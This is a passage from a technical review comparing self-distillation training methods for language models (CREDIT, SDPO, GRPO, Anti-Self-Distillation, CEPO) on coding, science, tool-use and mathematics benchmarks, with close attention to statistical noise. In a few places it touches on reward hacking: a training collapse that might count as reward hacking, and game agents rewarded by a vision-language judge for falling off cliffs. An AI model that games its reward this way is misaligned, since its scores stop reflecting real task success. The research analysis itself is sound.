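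CREDIT adds the feedback to both terms and replaces the general probability p(y) with scores under unrelated prompts. It also averages logarithms, whereas log p(y) is in principle the logarithm of an average over messages. The biggest difference is that CREDIT uses the formula to change the model's weights, while Li and colleagues applied it only when choosing replies from a trained model, which let them change λ without retraining.

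The penalty caused trouble even there. It worked against fluent text in general, and some ungrammatical replies got through. A λ below 1 should in theory have prevented this, but it didn't. Li and colleagues therefore penalised only the first few words, because the message has the most influence there and the ungrammatical parts tended to come later. They also added a term for the length of the reply, with a weight tuned on separate data. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* restates the objective with this term included:

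$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left\{\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y) + \gamma |y|\right\}$$

As *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out, this means that the program needs a list of candidate replies with their lengths.

CREDIT applies the same λ at every position. Late in a response, once the earlier text has revealed what the problem is, the correction probably mostly flattens the token distribution, making unlikely tokens slightly more likely. This is probably harmless at λ = 0.1, but a version that concentrates the penalty on early positions seems worth testing.

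Li and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to write the objective in a form that rewards replies from which one could guess the message:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left\{(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y)\right\}$$

Because p(x | y) can only be computed for a finished reply, they first generated a list of likely candidates, most of them grammatical, and then reranked it. CREDIT's restriction to the self-teacher's most likely tokens gives similar protection against ungrammatical text at each token.

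On film dialogue, subtracting the general log-probability raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written replies, from 1.28 to 1.74. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.0056 to 0.0184. On Twitter conversations, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86 with subtraction and to 5.22 with reranking. Human judges preferred the reranked replies to the original model's by a small margin, but Li and colleagues had told them to favour the more specific reply.

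Some of the new replies were clearly better. The model answered "How come you never say it?" with "Because I don't want to hurt you" instead of "I don't know". But its new reply to "I'm losing my grip" was "I'm the only one in the world", which is less bland than the old reply but not much more relevant.

*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) moved the idea into training. A second model learns to predict the message from the reply, and its predictions help train the model that writes replies. The method maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between message and reply, so the true value is at least as high as the bound. CREDIT instead overestimates S, so a rise in the estimate could simply mean that the error has grown.

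A method for training game-playing agents comes closer to penalising generic credit. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used a vision-language model to judge whether an agent's recent behaviour fulfilled an instruction such as climbing a ladder. Such models often give credit for behaviour that has little to do with the instruction. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents were rewarded even for falling off cliffs. The corrected reward for an instruction l is

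$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[l \text{ judged fulfilled}] - p(l),\ 0\right)$$

where the first term is 1 if the similarity score passes a strict threshold and 0 otherwise, and p(l) is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which it did. If the model sees a ladder being climbed 60% of the time, the reward for climbing falls from 1 to 0.4.

With one of the two reward models, subtracting p(l) raised the score from 0.137 to 0.162 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 31.2 to 37.5 in Minigrid, a navigation task. In Crafter, a survival game, it lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95. The gains are about as large as the reported uncertainty, but the loss is much larger. The pattern was the same with the other reward model. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the characteristics of Crafter. Some actions in a survival game may deserve credit often, so the penalty may take away reward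 the agent has earned, much as a strong penalty in CREDIT could remove a necessary import line.

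## Results in coding, science questions and tool use

Shen and colleagues compared CREDIT with SDPO and GRPO on programming problems, science questions and tool use. CREDIT had the highest average score with both models, but its lead over SDPO was mostly small, and the largest gains came from single training runs with small test sets.

### The experiments

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark and on ToolAlpaca, where the model has to call the right function for a user's request. ToolAlpaca has 4,046 training examples but only 68 test items. They trained only Qwen on LiveCodeBench. As in the SDPO experiments, those runs appear to train and test on the same 131 problems. Each score is the average share of correct attempts, with 16 attempts per question in science and tool use and four in coding.

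Shen and colleagues ran SDPO and CREDIT with the same batches, learning rate and self-teacher context, so only the reward differed. They compared values of λ, the strength of CREDIT's penalty, only on coding and kept it at 0.1 for everything else, so the science and tool-use scores don't benefit from tuning λ on their own test questions.

### Science questions and tool use

| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Materials | Tool use | Average |
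|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.8 | 36.2 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| GRPO | 29.4 | 59.4 | 60.8 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 58.4 |
| SDPO | 51.8 | 65.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| CREDIT | 52.4 | 66.4 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, untrained | 19.1 | 19.9 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 30.4 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 54.6 |
| SDPO | 42.0 | 66.8 | 71.4 | 77.2 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
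| CREDIT | 54.1 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 77.9 | 67.4 | 68.2 |

CREDIT raises SDPO's average by about one point with Qwen and by 4.4 points with OLMo. About four fifths of the OLMo gain comes from biology (42.0% to 54.1%) and tool use (61.5% to 67.4%). On the other three subjects, OLMo gained between 0.7 and 2.4 points.

CREDIT beat SDPO in nine of the ten comparisons and lost the tenth by 0.1 points. If the methods were equally good and each comparison were a coin flip, CREDIT would win nine or more about 1% of the time. This consistency is better evidence of a small general benefit than any single score in the table.

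Shen and colleagues suggest that simple feedback produces a larger generic component, and that CREDIT therefore helps most where the raw reward contains more noise than signal. The science results don't fit this very well. The feedback is a correct answer in all four subjects, yet OLMo's gain ranges from 0.7 points in materials science to 12.1 in biology. For the explanation to hold, the raw reward would have to be especially noisy for OLMo on biology. Measuring how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones would test this. Nguyen and colleagues did so for Qwen on biology questions and found that the reward separated them well.

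Another possibility is that SDPO's biology run with OLMo was unlucky. In the other three sciences, SDPO scored about as well with OLMo as with Qwen, or better, but in biology it scored almost ten points worse with OLMo, at 42.0%. If that was bad luck, a second SDPO run would probably have recovered part of the gap without any correction to the reward.

### Coding

On LiveCodeBench, Shen and colleagues also varied the number of unrelated prompts:

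| Unrelated prompts | Score | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SDPO) | 48.1% | 467 s |
| 1 | 49.8% | 472 s |
| 2 | 49.6% | 481 s |
| 8 | 50.6% | 607 s |
| 16 | 49.4% | 765 s |

With one unrelated prompt, CREDIT gains 1.7 points, about two problems out of 131, and takes 1% more time. With eight, it gains 2.5 points and takes 30% more time. Sixteen prompts give a worse result than eight. The scores show no trend beyond the first prompt, and Shen and colleagues reasonably conclude that one is enough.

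CREDIT also learned faster, reaching 45% after roughly 25 steps, compared with about 40 for SDPO and 120 for GRPO. Based on the times in the table, this took about 3.3 hours for CREDIT and 5.2 for SDPO. GRPO's responses more than doubled in length during training, while CREDIT's stayed shorter than SDPO's.

### How strong the penalty should be

Values of λ between 0.05 and 0.1 worked best on coding, and scores fell steadily as λ increased further. S, the prompt-specific part of the self-teacher's signal, also fell. Its average over the tokens the model wrote started near 0.18 for every λ and dropped to 0.07 when λ was 0.5.

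Shen and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Removing too much of the generic baseline weakens the update, so the model becomes more generic. This lowers S, which weakens the next update.

This explanation seems incomplete. A weak update would leave the model close to where it started, with S still near 0.18. For S to fall by more than half, training must have pushed the model towards text that depends less on the prompt. One possible cause is the penalty, which, according to the formulas, flattens the target distribution considerably at λ = 0.5 and can favour very unlikely tokens. Training towards this target might make the model's text more erratic and less suited to its prompt.

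The sweep supports only a light correction for generic credit. Removing more of it did not help, which suggests that either some of it is useful or the side effects of a strong penalty outweigh the benefits.

### Runs with a thinking trace

Qwen3-8B can write a long thinking trace before its answer, but Shen and colleagues switched this off in the main experiments. When they switched it on for coding and included the trace in the self-teacher's context, all three methods improved, with CREDIT improving the most, by 8.8 points.

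They then varied what the self-teacher saw, using CREDIT throughout. Showing it the solution without the thinking trace gave the best stable performance. Showing it the trace without the solution worked fastest at first, but the score peaked at 57.1% by step 35 and then collapsed to 26.7%, slightly below the 27.9% that Hübotter and colleagues measured for the untrained model without thinking. The score on the training tests also collapsed, so the drop wasn't just evaluation noise.

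Shen and colleagues suspect that without a solution to anchor the self-teacher, its predictions increasingly reinforce themselves. The penalty didn't prevent the collapse, but they don't report an SDPO run with the same context, so it is unclear whether the penalty delayed the collapse, hastened it or made no difference. Classifying the collapse as reward hacking would also require knowing whether the self-distillation reward kept rising while the score fell.

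As in the Sokoban experiments, more dependence on the prompt didn't always go with better performance. S was lowest in the run that collapsed, as expected if it measures useful credit, but it was highest when the self-teacher saw both the trace and the solution, a setup that didn't perform best.

### How much of the gain could be noise

The published 95% intervals for science and tool use are wide, at 5 to 12 points on either side of each score. With OLMo, the biology scores are 42.0 ± 11.7 for SDPO and 54.1 ± 11.4 for CREDIT. If these errors are independent, the 12.1-point difference has a margin of about ±16 points. In tool use, the 5.9-point gain with OLMo corresponds to four of the 68 test items.

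The averages are more precise. Combining the intervals in the same way gives a margin of about ±5.7 points for the difference between CREDIT's average and SDPO's. CREDIT's leads of 1.1 and 4.4 points fall within that margin. SDPO's leads over GRPO, 7.6 and 9.2 points, are well outside the corresponding margin. These margins are somewhat too wide for comparing CREDIT with SDPO, because both methods answered the same test questions. Comparing them question by question would cancel much of the error, but Shen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

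The intervals also cover only the choice of test questions. A second training run with a different random seed would produce a different model, and Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs. Other work gives very different impressions of how much this matters:

- *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* trained the same setup three times and found a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs.
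- *SD-Search* trained three methods five times each. On a test with 125 questions, nearly the size of the coding benchmark, the standard deviations were 2.2 to 2.8 points.
- *Projected Distillation* had three runs of one method that scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same mathematics test.

These figures come from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), *SD-Search* (2026) and *Projected Distillation* (2026). A gap of 1.7 points between two single runs would be fairly convincing if the standard deviation per run were 0.5 points, but unremarkable if it were 2.5.

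SDPO may be one of the steadier methods. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found that SDPO's gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights, were nearly identical across seeds. On a measure where 0 means no noise, they scored at most 0.05, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO. But small differences can compound over a whole run, and CREDIT adds noise by drawing unrelated prompts at random.

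The coding runs with different numbers of unrelated prompts are also rough repeats of one another, because the method barely changes between them. All four beat SDPO, and their scores differ by at most 1.2 points, which makes a real gain more likely. But all four are compared with the same SDPO run, and its score of 48.1% may be a little low. Hübotter and colleagues got 48.8% for SDPO in their main comparison and 49.3% in a separate test of the slowly updated teacher. The true gain on coding is probably closer to one point than to 2.5.

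Repeating the runs would be feasible. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the same coding benchmark with three seeds for each kind of self-teacher context.

Shen and colleagues tested each model every five steps and reported the highest score, which also tends to inflate the results. If a model has levelled off and its measured score fluctuates with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten independent measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average. In a mathematics example from Robert and Qader, a model's best checkpoint scored 43.9% and its final one 41.1%. Shen and colleagues used the same rule for every method, so much of the inflation should cancel when the methods are compared. Any remaining bias favours the method whose scores fluctuate more. On coding, that was probably not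 CREDIT, because its training was more stable.

### Other explanations for the gain

Even if the gain is real, it could come from something other than removing generic credit. Robert and Qader point out that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not of OLMo models. This effect therefore can't explain CREDIT's larger gains with OLMo, so it was useful to test both model families.

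A more general worry is that training changes how decisive or varied a model's responses are, whatever the feedback contains. For plain self-distillation, He and colleagues compared six kinds of self-teacher context, including one with nothing added, and found that the final improvement rose in proportion to the self-teacher's initial lead over the student. Their fitted line predicts almost no improvement when that lead is zero. Self-distillation on coding problems therefore seems to need informative context, and SDPO's gains are unlikely to be a side effect of training in general.

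CREDIT has no equivalent check, and Shen and colleagues didn't test its flattening effect separately. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) includes another useful control. Its method reduces the credit of tokens whose probability is unstable when the prompt changes but the answer stays the same. The control shuffled these corrections among the tokens of each response, keeping their sizes but applying them to the wrong tokens. The shuffled version did worse on mathematics problems, so the placement of the corrections mattered there. Shuffling CREDIT's baseline among the candidate tokens at each position would test whether placement matters for CREDIT too.

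The penalty could also work by changing the style of responses. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) found in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* that moving a model towards a self-teacher that had seen a solution made its responses shorter and more confident. Moving it away made them longer, whether the solution was right or wrong. CREDIT combines a pull towards a teacher with a weaker push away from one. If the push mainly restored hesitation and checking, CREDIT's responses should be longer than SDPO's. They were shorter on coding, which counts against this explanation for coding. Shen and colleagues don't report lengths for science or tool use, where the gains with OLMo were largest.

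### Whether the output became less generic

The benchmark scores measure whether the models solved more problems, not whether they wrote less generic text. Shen and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the trained models' output. Their token maps only show how the signal treats selected responses. Shorter responses could mean less boilerplate or just less explanation.

The closest evidence is the record of S during training. S fell as λ increased in the sweep, whereas a penalty on generic text should raise S by making the model's responses more specific. However, each run measured S with its own slowly updated self-teacher, so some of the fall could come from changes in the scorer.

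A fair test would sample new responses from the trained SDPO and CREDIT models and score both sets with the same frozen model. Retrieval accuracy, as in *RAGEN-2*, would show whether each response still matched its own prompt. The test requires no further training.

### Comparisons with other groups' results

No one seems to have published an attempt to reproduce CREDIT as of early October 2026. Later papers on similar methods use other baselines. Pan and colleagues, for example, compare their method with GRPO and four kinds of self-distillation, but not with CREDIT.

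*I-SDPO* (2026) reports averages over the same four sciences of 56.7% for GRPO and 65.7% for SDPO. The Qwen runs by Shen and colleagues average 55.5% and 65.5%, so their baselines look sound. CREDIT raises their SDPO average by 0.7 points, to 66.2%. I-SDPO uses self-distillation selectively and learns from ordinary rewards when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It reaches 70.3%, 4.6 points above its own SDPO baseline, although nobody has run it side by side with CREDIT.

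Some SDPO results are better than CREDIT's. On four science subjects, Agrawal and colleagues measured SDPO at 73.0% with Qwen and 68.8% with OLMo, while CREDIT averages 66.2% and 68.4%. Hübotter and colleagues reported 70.2% for SDPO across both models and all five tasks, compared with 67.6% for CREDIT. Their self-teacher saw a successful response, which may well be more useful than an answer alone.

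Hübotter and colleagues also reported a higher GRPO average, at 66.6% compared with 56.5% in the runs by Shen and colleagues. GRPO doesn't use the feedback, so this gap must have another cause, such as longer training or the improved version of GRPO that Hübotter and colleagues used. The contrast is clearest in biology, where GRPO reached only about 29% with either model in the runs by Shen and colleagues but was ahead of SDPO on both models after five hours in the earlier experiments. Differences in training setup therefore seem to affect these scores at least as much as CREDIT's correction does, and CREDIT's largest gain is in biology, where results vary most between groups.

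## Mathematics, and shortcuts that do depend on the prompt

CREDIT's benchmarks don't include competition mathematics, where ordinary self-distillation often does worse than GRPO. In May 2026 the same research group published an explanation for this failure. The self-teacher sees a finished solution, so it favours the wording of someone who no longer has to search for one, and training passes that wording on to a student model that still has to search. This is a different problem from rewarding text that ignores the prompt.

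### Rewarding the wording of someone who knows the answer

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* examines the rewards for individual tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition. The self-teacher has a correct solution in its context, along with a note on whether the student's answer was right. The solution makes words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds" much more likely, so self-distillation rewards them, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" become less likely. The log-probability of some tokens falls by 20 nats or more, and a drop of 20 nats divides a token's probability by almost 500 million.

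The self-teacher rarely needs these words because the solution already shows which approach works, but the student may need them to catch a mistake. Suppose the student writes "Wait" 20% of the time after a doubtful step, and the self-teacher assigns it a probability of 2%. Training then pushes the student toward 2%, even though the student is no better at avoiding doubtful steps.

CREDIT would barely help. If the self-teacher also gives "Wait" 2% under unrelated prompts, CREDIT's target at λ = 0.1 is 2.9%.

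### Reversing the sign

The remedy is to push the student away from the self-teacher. The method, Anti-Self-Distillation, keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole response and adds a term for each token. If ρ is the self-teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, the term is

$$a_t = -\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{2}$$

multiplied by a weight of 0.5. Ordinary self-distillation would use ln ρ, which has the opposite sign. Before weighting, a token that is ten times less likely with the solution in view gets +0.30, and one that is four times more likely gets −0.46. The bonus can't exceed 0.35 however small ρ is, which stops a few extreme values from dominating the update. The penalty has no such limit. This formula comes from increasing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between student and self-teacher instead of reducing it.

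Ordinary self-distillation stops changing the student once it matches the self-teacher, but the extra term, which pushes the student away, has no such stopping point. The program therefore monitors the entropy of the self-teacher's next-token predictions. It records the median entropy over the first five training steps, then switches the extra term off when entropy falls below 93% of that median and back on when it recovers. When the self-teacher is nearly certain of every next token, most of the remaining probabilities are so small that their ratios carry little information.

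The paper tests this on five models, with 200 training steps each. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | With ordinary self-distillation | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
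| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5 | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |

Ordinary self-distillation did worse than GRPO on every model, and the reversed version did better. All the trained results are somewhat inflated because they come from the checkpoints with the best average test scores. The 30.6 for Qwen3-8B is also less certain, because an appendix lists the same average and the same five test scores for a different run, which used the KL divergence to move away from the self-teacher. One of the two rows may be mislabelled. The broader pattern doesn't depend on that row, since Qwen3-30B-A3B shows a similar gap.

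The reversed method beat GRPO on two coding benchmarks, by 1.2 points on one and 2.3 on the other. The paper reports no ordinary self-distillation run on coding, so these gains don't show that the usual sign is wrong for coding.

### Why the reversal might work

The paper's explanation is that the reversed signal protects the words that drive the search for a solution. The starting scores fit this. Before training, Qwen3-8B scores 25.5% on AIME 2024 in this paper, while *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* measured 75.1% for the same model, almost certainly with thinking mode on. Anti-Self-Distillation raises the score to 78.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from restoring the long, exploratory reasoning that the model could already produce in thinking mode.

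Whether the solution's content matters is less clear. When the researchers removed the self-teacher, so that the extra term depended only on the student's own probabilities, training collapsed within about 70 steps on all three models. They take this as strong evidence that the gain depends on the privileged information, but the result shows only that a signal made from the student's own confidence fails. Baumann and colleagues found that moving away from a self-teacher lengthened responses whether its solution was right or wrong, so a self-teacher given a solution to a different problem would have been a better control.

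The self-teacher's prompt may also have contributed to the failure of ordinary self-distillation. In the printed mathematics example, a correct solution appears under the heading "Your previous attempt", followed by "Previous assessment: Your answer is incorrect." The assessment refers to the student's response, which comes later, and the paper describes this contrast as deliberate. A model could easily take it to mean that the correct solution is wrong. The self-teacher would then steer away from good reasoning, and reversing the sign would help for a reason unrelated to hesitation. A run with clearer labels would test this.

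Another experiment raises doubts about the role of words like "Wait", because suppressing them doesn't seem to be enough to make self-distillation fail. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that self-teachers made such words less likely both in training setups that improved the student and in setups that harmed it. When the researchers ignored or reduced the loss at these words, the trained student's use of them changed by about 1% or less, and its accuracy didn't improve. These were single runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and removing a penalty is a weaker intervention than adding a reward.

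The paper also claims that adding the token rewards can't change which policies are optimal, because the rewards sum to a change in the feedback's log-probability. This claim seems too strong. The result it relies on, from earlier work on reward shaping, requires the added rewards to have the same total for every complete response to a prompt. Here the total is the PMI between response and feedback, which varies, so of two correct responses, the one that fits the feedback better would earn more.

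### Whether generic tokens carry any signal

The two papers from this group seem to contradict each other about generic tokens. In the coding example from Shen and colleagues, the raw reward is about as high on "import" and a stock opening as on the choice of algorithm. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* reports that generic tokens in mathematics carry no signal.

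Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "generic". The mathematics paper calls a token generic when its probability is the same with and without the solution. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, so these tokens earn zero by definition. CREDIT's definition depends instead on swapping the prompt, so a generic token can earn a large reward. "Given", "holds" and "Wait" would fit almost any written solution, so they may well be generic in CREDIT's sense, although the credit for "Wait" is negative. Nobody appears to have run the swap test on these words.

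Normalisation could explain more of it, because Shen and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their coding maps, while the mathematics paper reports unscaled values. Suppose an import line has a reward of 0, the algorithm's name 0.1 and a faulty token −1.0. Subtracting the average changes these to 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7. The import line then appears to be rewarded almost as much as the algorithm's name, although its original reward was 0.

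The task may also matter, because a correct program in the feedback often contains the same import line the student wrote, whereas two mathematical solutions rarely share whole lines. But all-purpose words also receive credit in mathematics. Pan and colleagues measured rewards about three times as large on style tokens as on mathematical ones. Feedback alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because both self-teachers can see a successful attempt and an assessment of the student's response.

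The models also differ, with the coding maps coming from Qwen3-8B and the mathematics plots from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. If a model already writes its stock phrases with near certainty, there is almost no room to reward them. Neither paper compares the two tasks using the same model and unscaled rewards, so the difference in models could contribute to the disagreement. The definitions and the rescaling probably account for most of the disagreement, because they could produce it even if the underlying rewards were similar.

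### Choices that depend on a hidden answer

Privileged information is anything the self-teacher sees that the student won't have at inference time. Leakage happens when training pushes the student to imitate choices that only this information justifies.

Suppose a type of problem allows two substitutions, and each is the right one half the time. The self-teacher has the solution and picks the right substitution with 90% probability. The student can't tell from the problem which one will work, so it minimizes the KL divergence from teacher to student by averaging the self-teacher's choices, which gives each substitution a 50% probability. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that such an average is at least as uncertain as the self-teacher's distributions are on average. Here the student's entropy is 0.69 nats and the self-teacher's is 0.33, so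 imitating a confident teacher can leave the student less decisive.

The student can also lower the loss on the training problems by memorising which choice goes with which problem, without learning how to make that choice, because each problem always comes with the same solution. *CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that this should get worse over time. As the student improves, the useful part of the update shrinks, while a part that depends on the particular answer remains and drives the student to associate problems directly with answers.

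This shortcut depends on the prompt, so tests for prompt-ignoring text can miss it. If a student has memorised the answer to every training problem, its responses would clearly match their prompts and its retrieval accuracy would be high. CREDIT's penalty covers only some of the leakage. When the self-teacher copies an answer from the feedback, that answer stays likely even if the prompt changes, so CREDIT treats it as generic and slightly reduces its credit. But a choice that requires both the problem and its solution keeps its credit.

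Leakage should matter most where the self-teacher relies heavily on the solution. In a test from *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a model continued partial responses with and without the solution. Seeing the solution raised the success rate from 37% to 77% on responses that had originally failed, but only from 95% to 99% on those that had ended correctly. About 72% of the responses used in training never reached a verified answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Most of the training therefore takes place where the student is least able to reproduce the self-teacher's choices.

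The same paper proposes a method called OASIS, which trains only on correct responses. For each problem, the student writes eight attempts, and the program keeps the shortest correct one. The self-teacher sees another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. These are the gains over the untrained model, averaged over three competitions:

| Qwen3 model | Ordinary self-distillation | OASIS |
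|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | +3.05 | +3.64 |
| 4B | +1.98 | +3.84 |
| 8B | +0.14 | +3.19 |

These results are consistent with leakage, but OASIS changes which responses the student trains on, their length and the self-teacher's input. Most of the scores come from single training runs. OASIS also generates far more tokens, 43.5 million compared with 2.8 million for the smallest model.

### Self-teachers with an unrelated solution, or none

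If self-distillation works because the feedback is relevant, replacing that feedback with a solution to another problem should remove most of the gain. Three papers from September 2026 bear on this prediction. All three study OPSD, which shows a frozen self-teacher a reference solution, and use the KL divergence from teacher to student.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* trained five models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for 100 steps. The self-teacher saw the correct solution, only the final answer, or a problem and solution from a different dataset. The student saw only its own problem throughout. This table gives the change in average accuracy from the untrained models, in percentage points, for two limits on the length of training responses:

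| Self-teacher's extra text | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

With short responses, the correct solution was 1.6 points better than an unrelated one, but with longer responses it was no better. The poor result for bare answers is more surprising. In a further test with two models, wrong answers did about as well as right ones. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct integer answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with all three kinds of answer. How the self-teacher responds to being given an answer evidently depends little on whether the answer is correct.

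The size of the training signal supports the same conclusion. Before training, the average KL divergence between self-teacher and student was 0.108 with the correct solution and 0.054 with an unrelated one. Irrelevant text can therefore produce a signal half as large as relevant text does, although the two signals may fall on different tokens.

Zhang and colleagues compared reference material more finely. They built a set of 5,319 problems, each with six references that ranged from a bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, all with the same final answer. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on direct responses, and they tested it in thinking mode. The self-teacher was in thinking mode throughout, including in the runs where it had no reference. After 100 steps, accuracy had changed as follows:

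| Reference | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| None | +1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | +1.67 |
| Correct answer | +2.41 |
| Complete reasoning trace | +2.38 |
| Polished solution | +3.10 |

The polished solution was 1.30 points better than no reference (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for six comparisons. In separate single runs, swapping in a polished solution to a different problem lowered the result by 1.95 points, and swapping in a list of key steps for a different problem lowered it by 2.15. The reference's relevance therefore seems to matter somewhat, although much of the gain appears without any reference.

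With another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace scored 2.0 points higher than no reference after 50 steps. By step 100, every version Zhang and colleagues tested had fallen below the untrained model. With the same references, both models also got worse instead of better when trained on long responses written in thinking mode. The student's responses during training may matter more than how much of the solution the self-teacher sees.

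A self-teacher with no reference can still teach something here because its thinking mode differs from the student's. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* found the same effect. When the self-teacher used thinking mode and the student answered directly, average accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the solution and to 55.4% without it. About 70% of the gain therefore remained without any privileged information.

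The third paper, *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, estimated how much of the KL divergence came from each part of the self-teacher's prompt. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the thinking-mode template accounted for 55.0%, the headings and instructions around the reference for 15.4%, and the reference's content for 29.6%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the content accounted for only 17.3%. The reference's content therefore supplies a minority of the signal that reaches the student, although relevant content does make the self-teacher better at solving problems. In the continuation test, an unrelated solution even made the larger model worse.

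These experiments suggest that a relevant solution adds between zero and about two points for small models on competition mathematics. This can still be a large share of the total gain, which is also small. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, 58% of the gain from a polished solution appeared without any reference.

The controls may understate what a relevant solution could do. All three papers cap each token's contribution to the loss at 0.05 to stop a few tokens from dominating. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* shows that this cap removes the direct upward push on the tokens that the solution makes much more likely.

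These numbers also don't apply to CREDIT's coding results. In SDPO, the self-teacher and student use the same thinking mode, so without feedback the self-teacher starts out identical to the student and provides no learning signal. The results of He and colleagues also suggest that informative feedback accounts for most of the improvement on coding. A coding run with unrelated feedback would test this more directly and complement the swap test.

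### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

If an answer of any kind changes the self-teacher's wording, one can cancel that effect by comparing a self-teacher that sees the right answer with one that sees a wrong answer. CEPO, the method that Heakl and colleagues propose, does this. The wrong answer comes from a failed attempt at the same problem, so it costs no extra generation. CEPO keeps GRPO's advantage A for the whole response and adjusts it for each token:

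$$\hat{A}_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\left(\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, a^+, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, a^-, y_{<t})}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}\right)\right]$$

Here a⁺ is the right answer, a⁻ is the wrong one, and clipping keeps the ratio between 0.5 and 1.5. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over 25 training steps. Suppose a token in a correct response has a 40% probability when the right answer is in view and 10% when the wrong one is. The ratio is 4, clipping reduces it to 1.5, and at the initial λ the token gets 1.25 times the usual credit. A token that is equally likely with either answer in view gets the usual credit.

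Comparing answers and comparing prompts remove different shortcuts. The table below uses invented probabilities for five pieces of text. The last three columns give the ordinary self-distillation reward, that reward minus the credit the text would earn under an unrelated prompt, and the logarithm of CEPO's ratio before clipping. The third and fourth texts are mistakes or shortcuts that only one of the two comparisons catches.

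| Text | No answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Ordinary reward | Prompt comparison | Answer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock opening | 10% | 40% | 40% | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wait" | 20% | 5% | 5% | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| The right answer, stated without a derivation | 5% | 80% | 5% | 2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |
| A wrong step that the right answer alone doesn't expose | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |
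| A choice that only the solution justifies | 5% | 50% | 5% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The prompt comparison assumes that the first three texts would earn the same credit under an unrelated prompt, and that the last two would earn none. It subtracts that credit in full, whereas CREDIT applies a milder penalty on likelihood. Both comparisons cancel the credit for the stock opening and the penalty on "Wait". Unlike the answer comparison, the prompt comparison also removes credit for announcing the answer, but it does not penalise the wrong step. The answer comparison does, because the wrong answer makes that step more likely. Neither removes the leakage in the last row. Reversing the sign, as Anti-Self-Distillation does, would penalise the last row but reward "Wait" even where it is useless.

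Heakl and colleagues describe CEPO's update as free of leakage, meaning that it contains no sum over the vocabulary weighted by the right answer and that the answer can't change the sign of a token's credit. The restriction on sign is a safeguard, since a failed response can't earn positive credit by hinting at the answer. Leaving out the sum offers less protection than it seems to, because the program samples tokens from the whole vocabulary, so the update averaged over many samples still depends on the answer throughout the vocabulary. Clipping and the fall of λ to zero limit the strength of that influence.

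They trained two vision-language models for 50 steps on geometry problems with diagrams, and tested them on five other benchmarks:

| | Untrained | GRPO | SDPO | CEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.7 | 41.2 | 35.7 | 43.4 |
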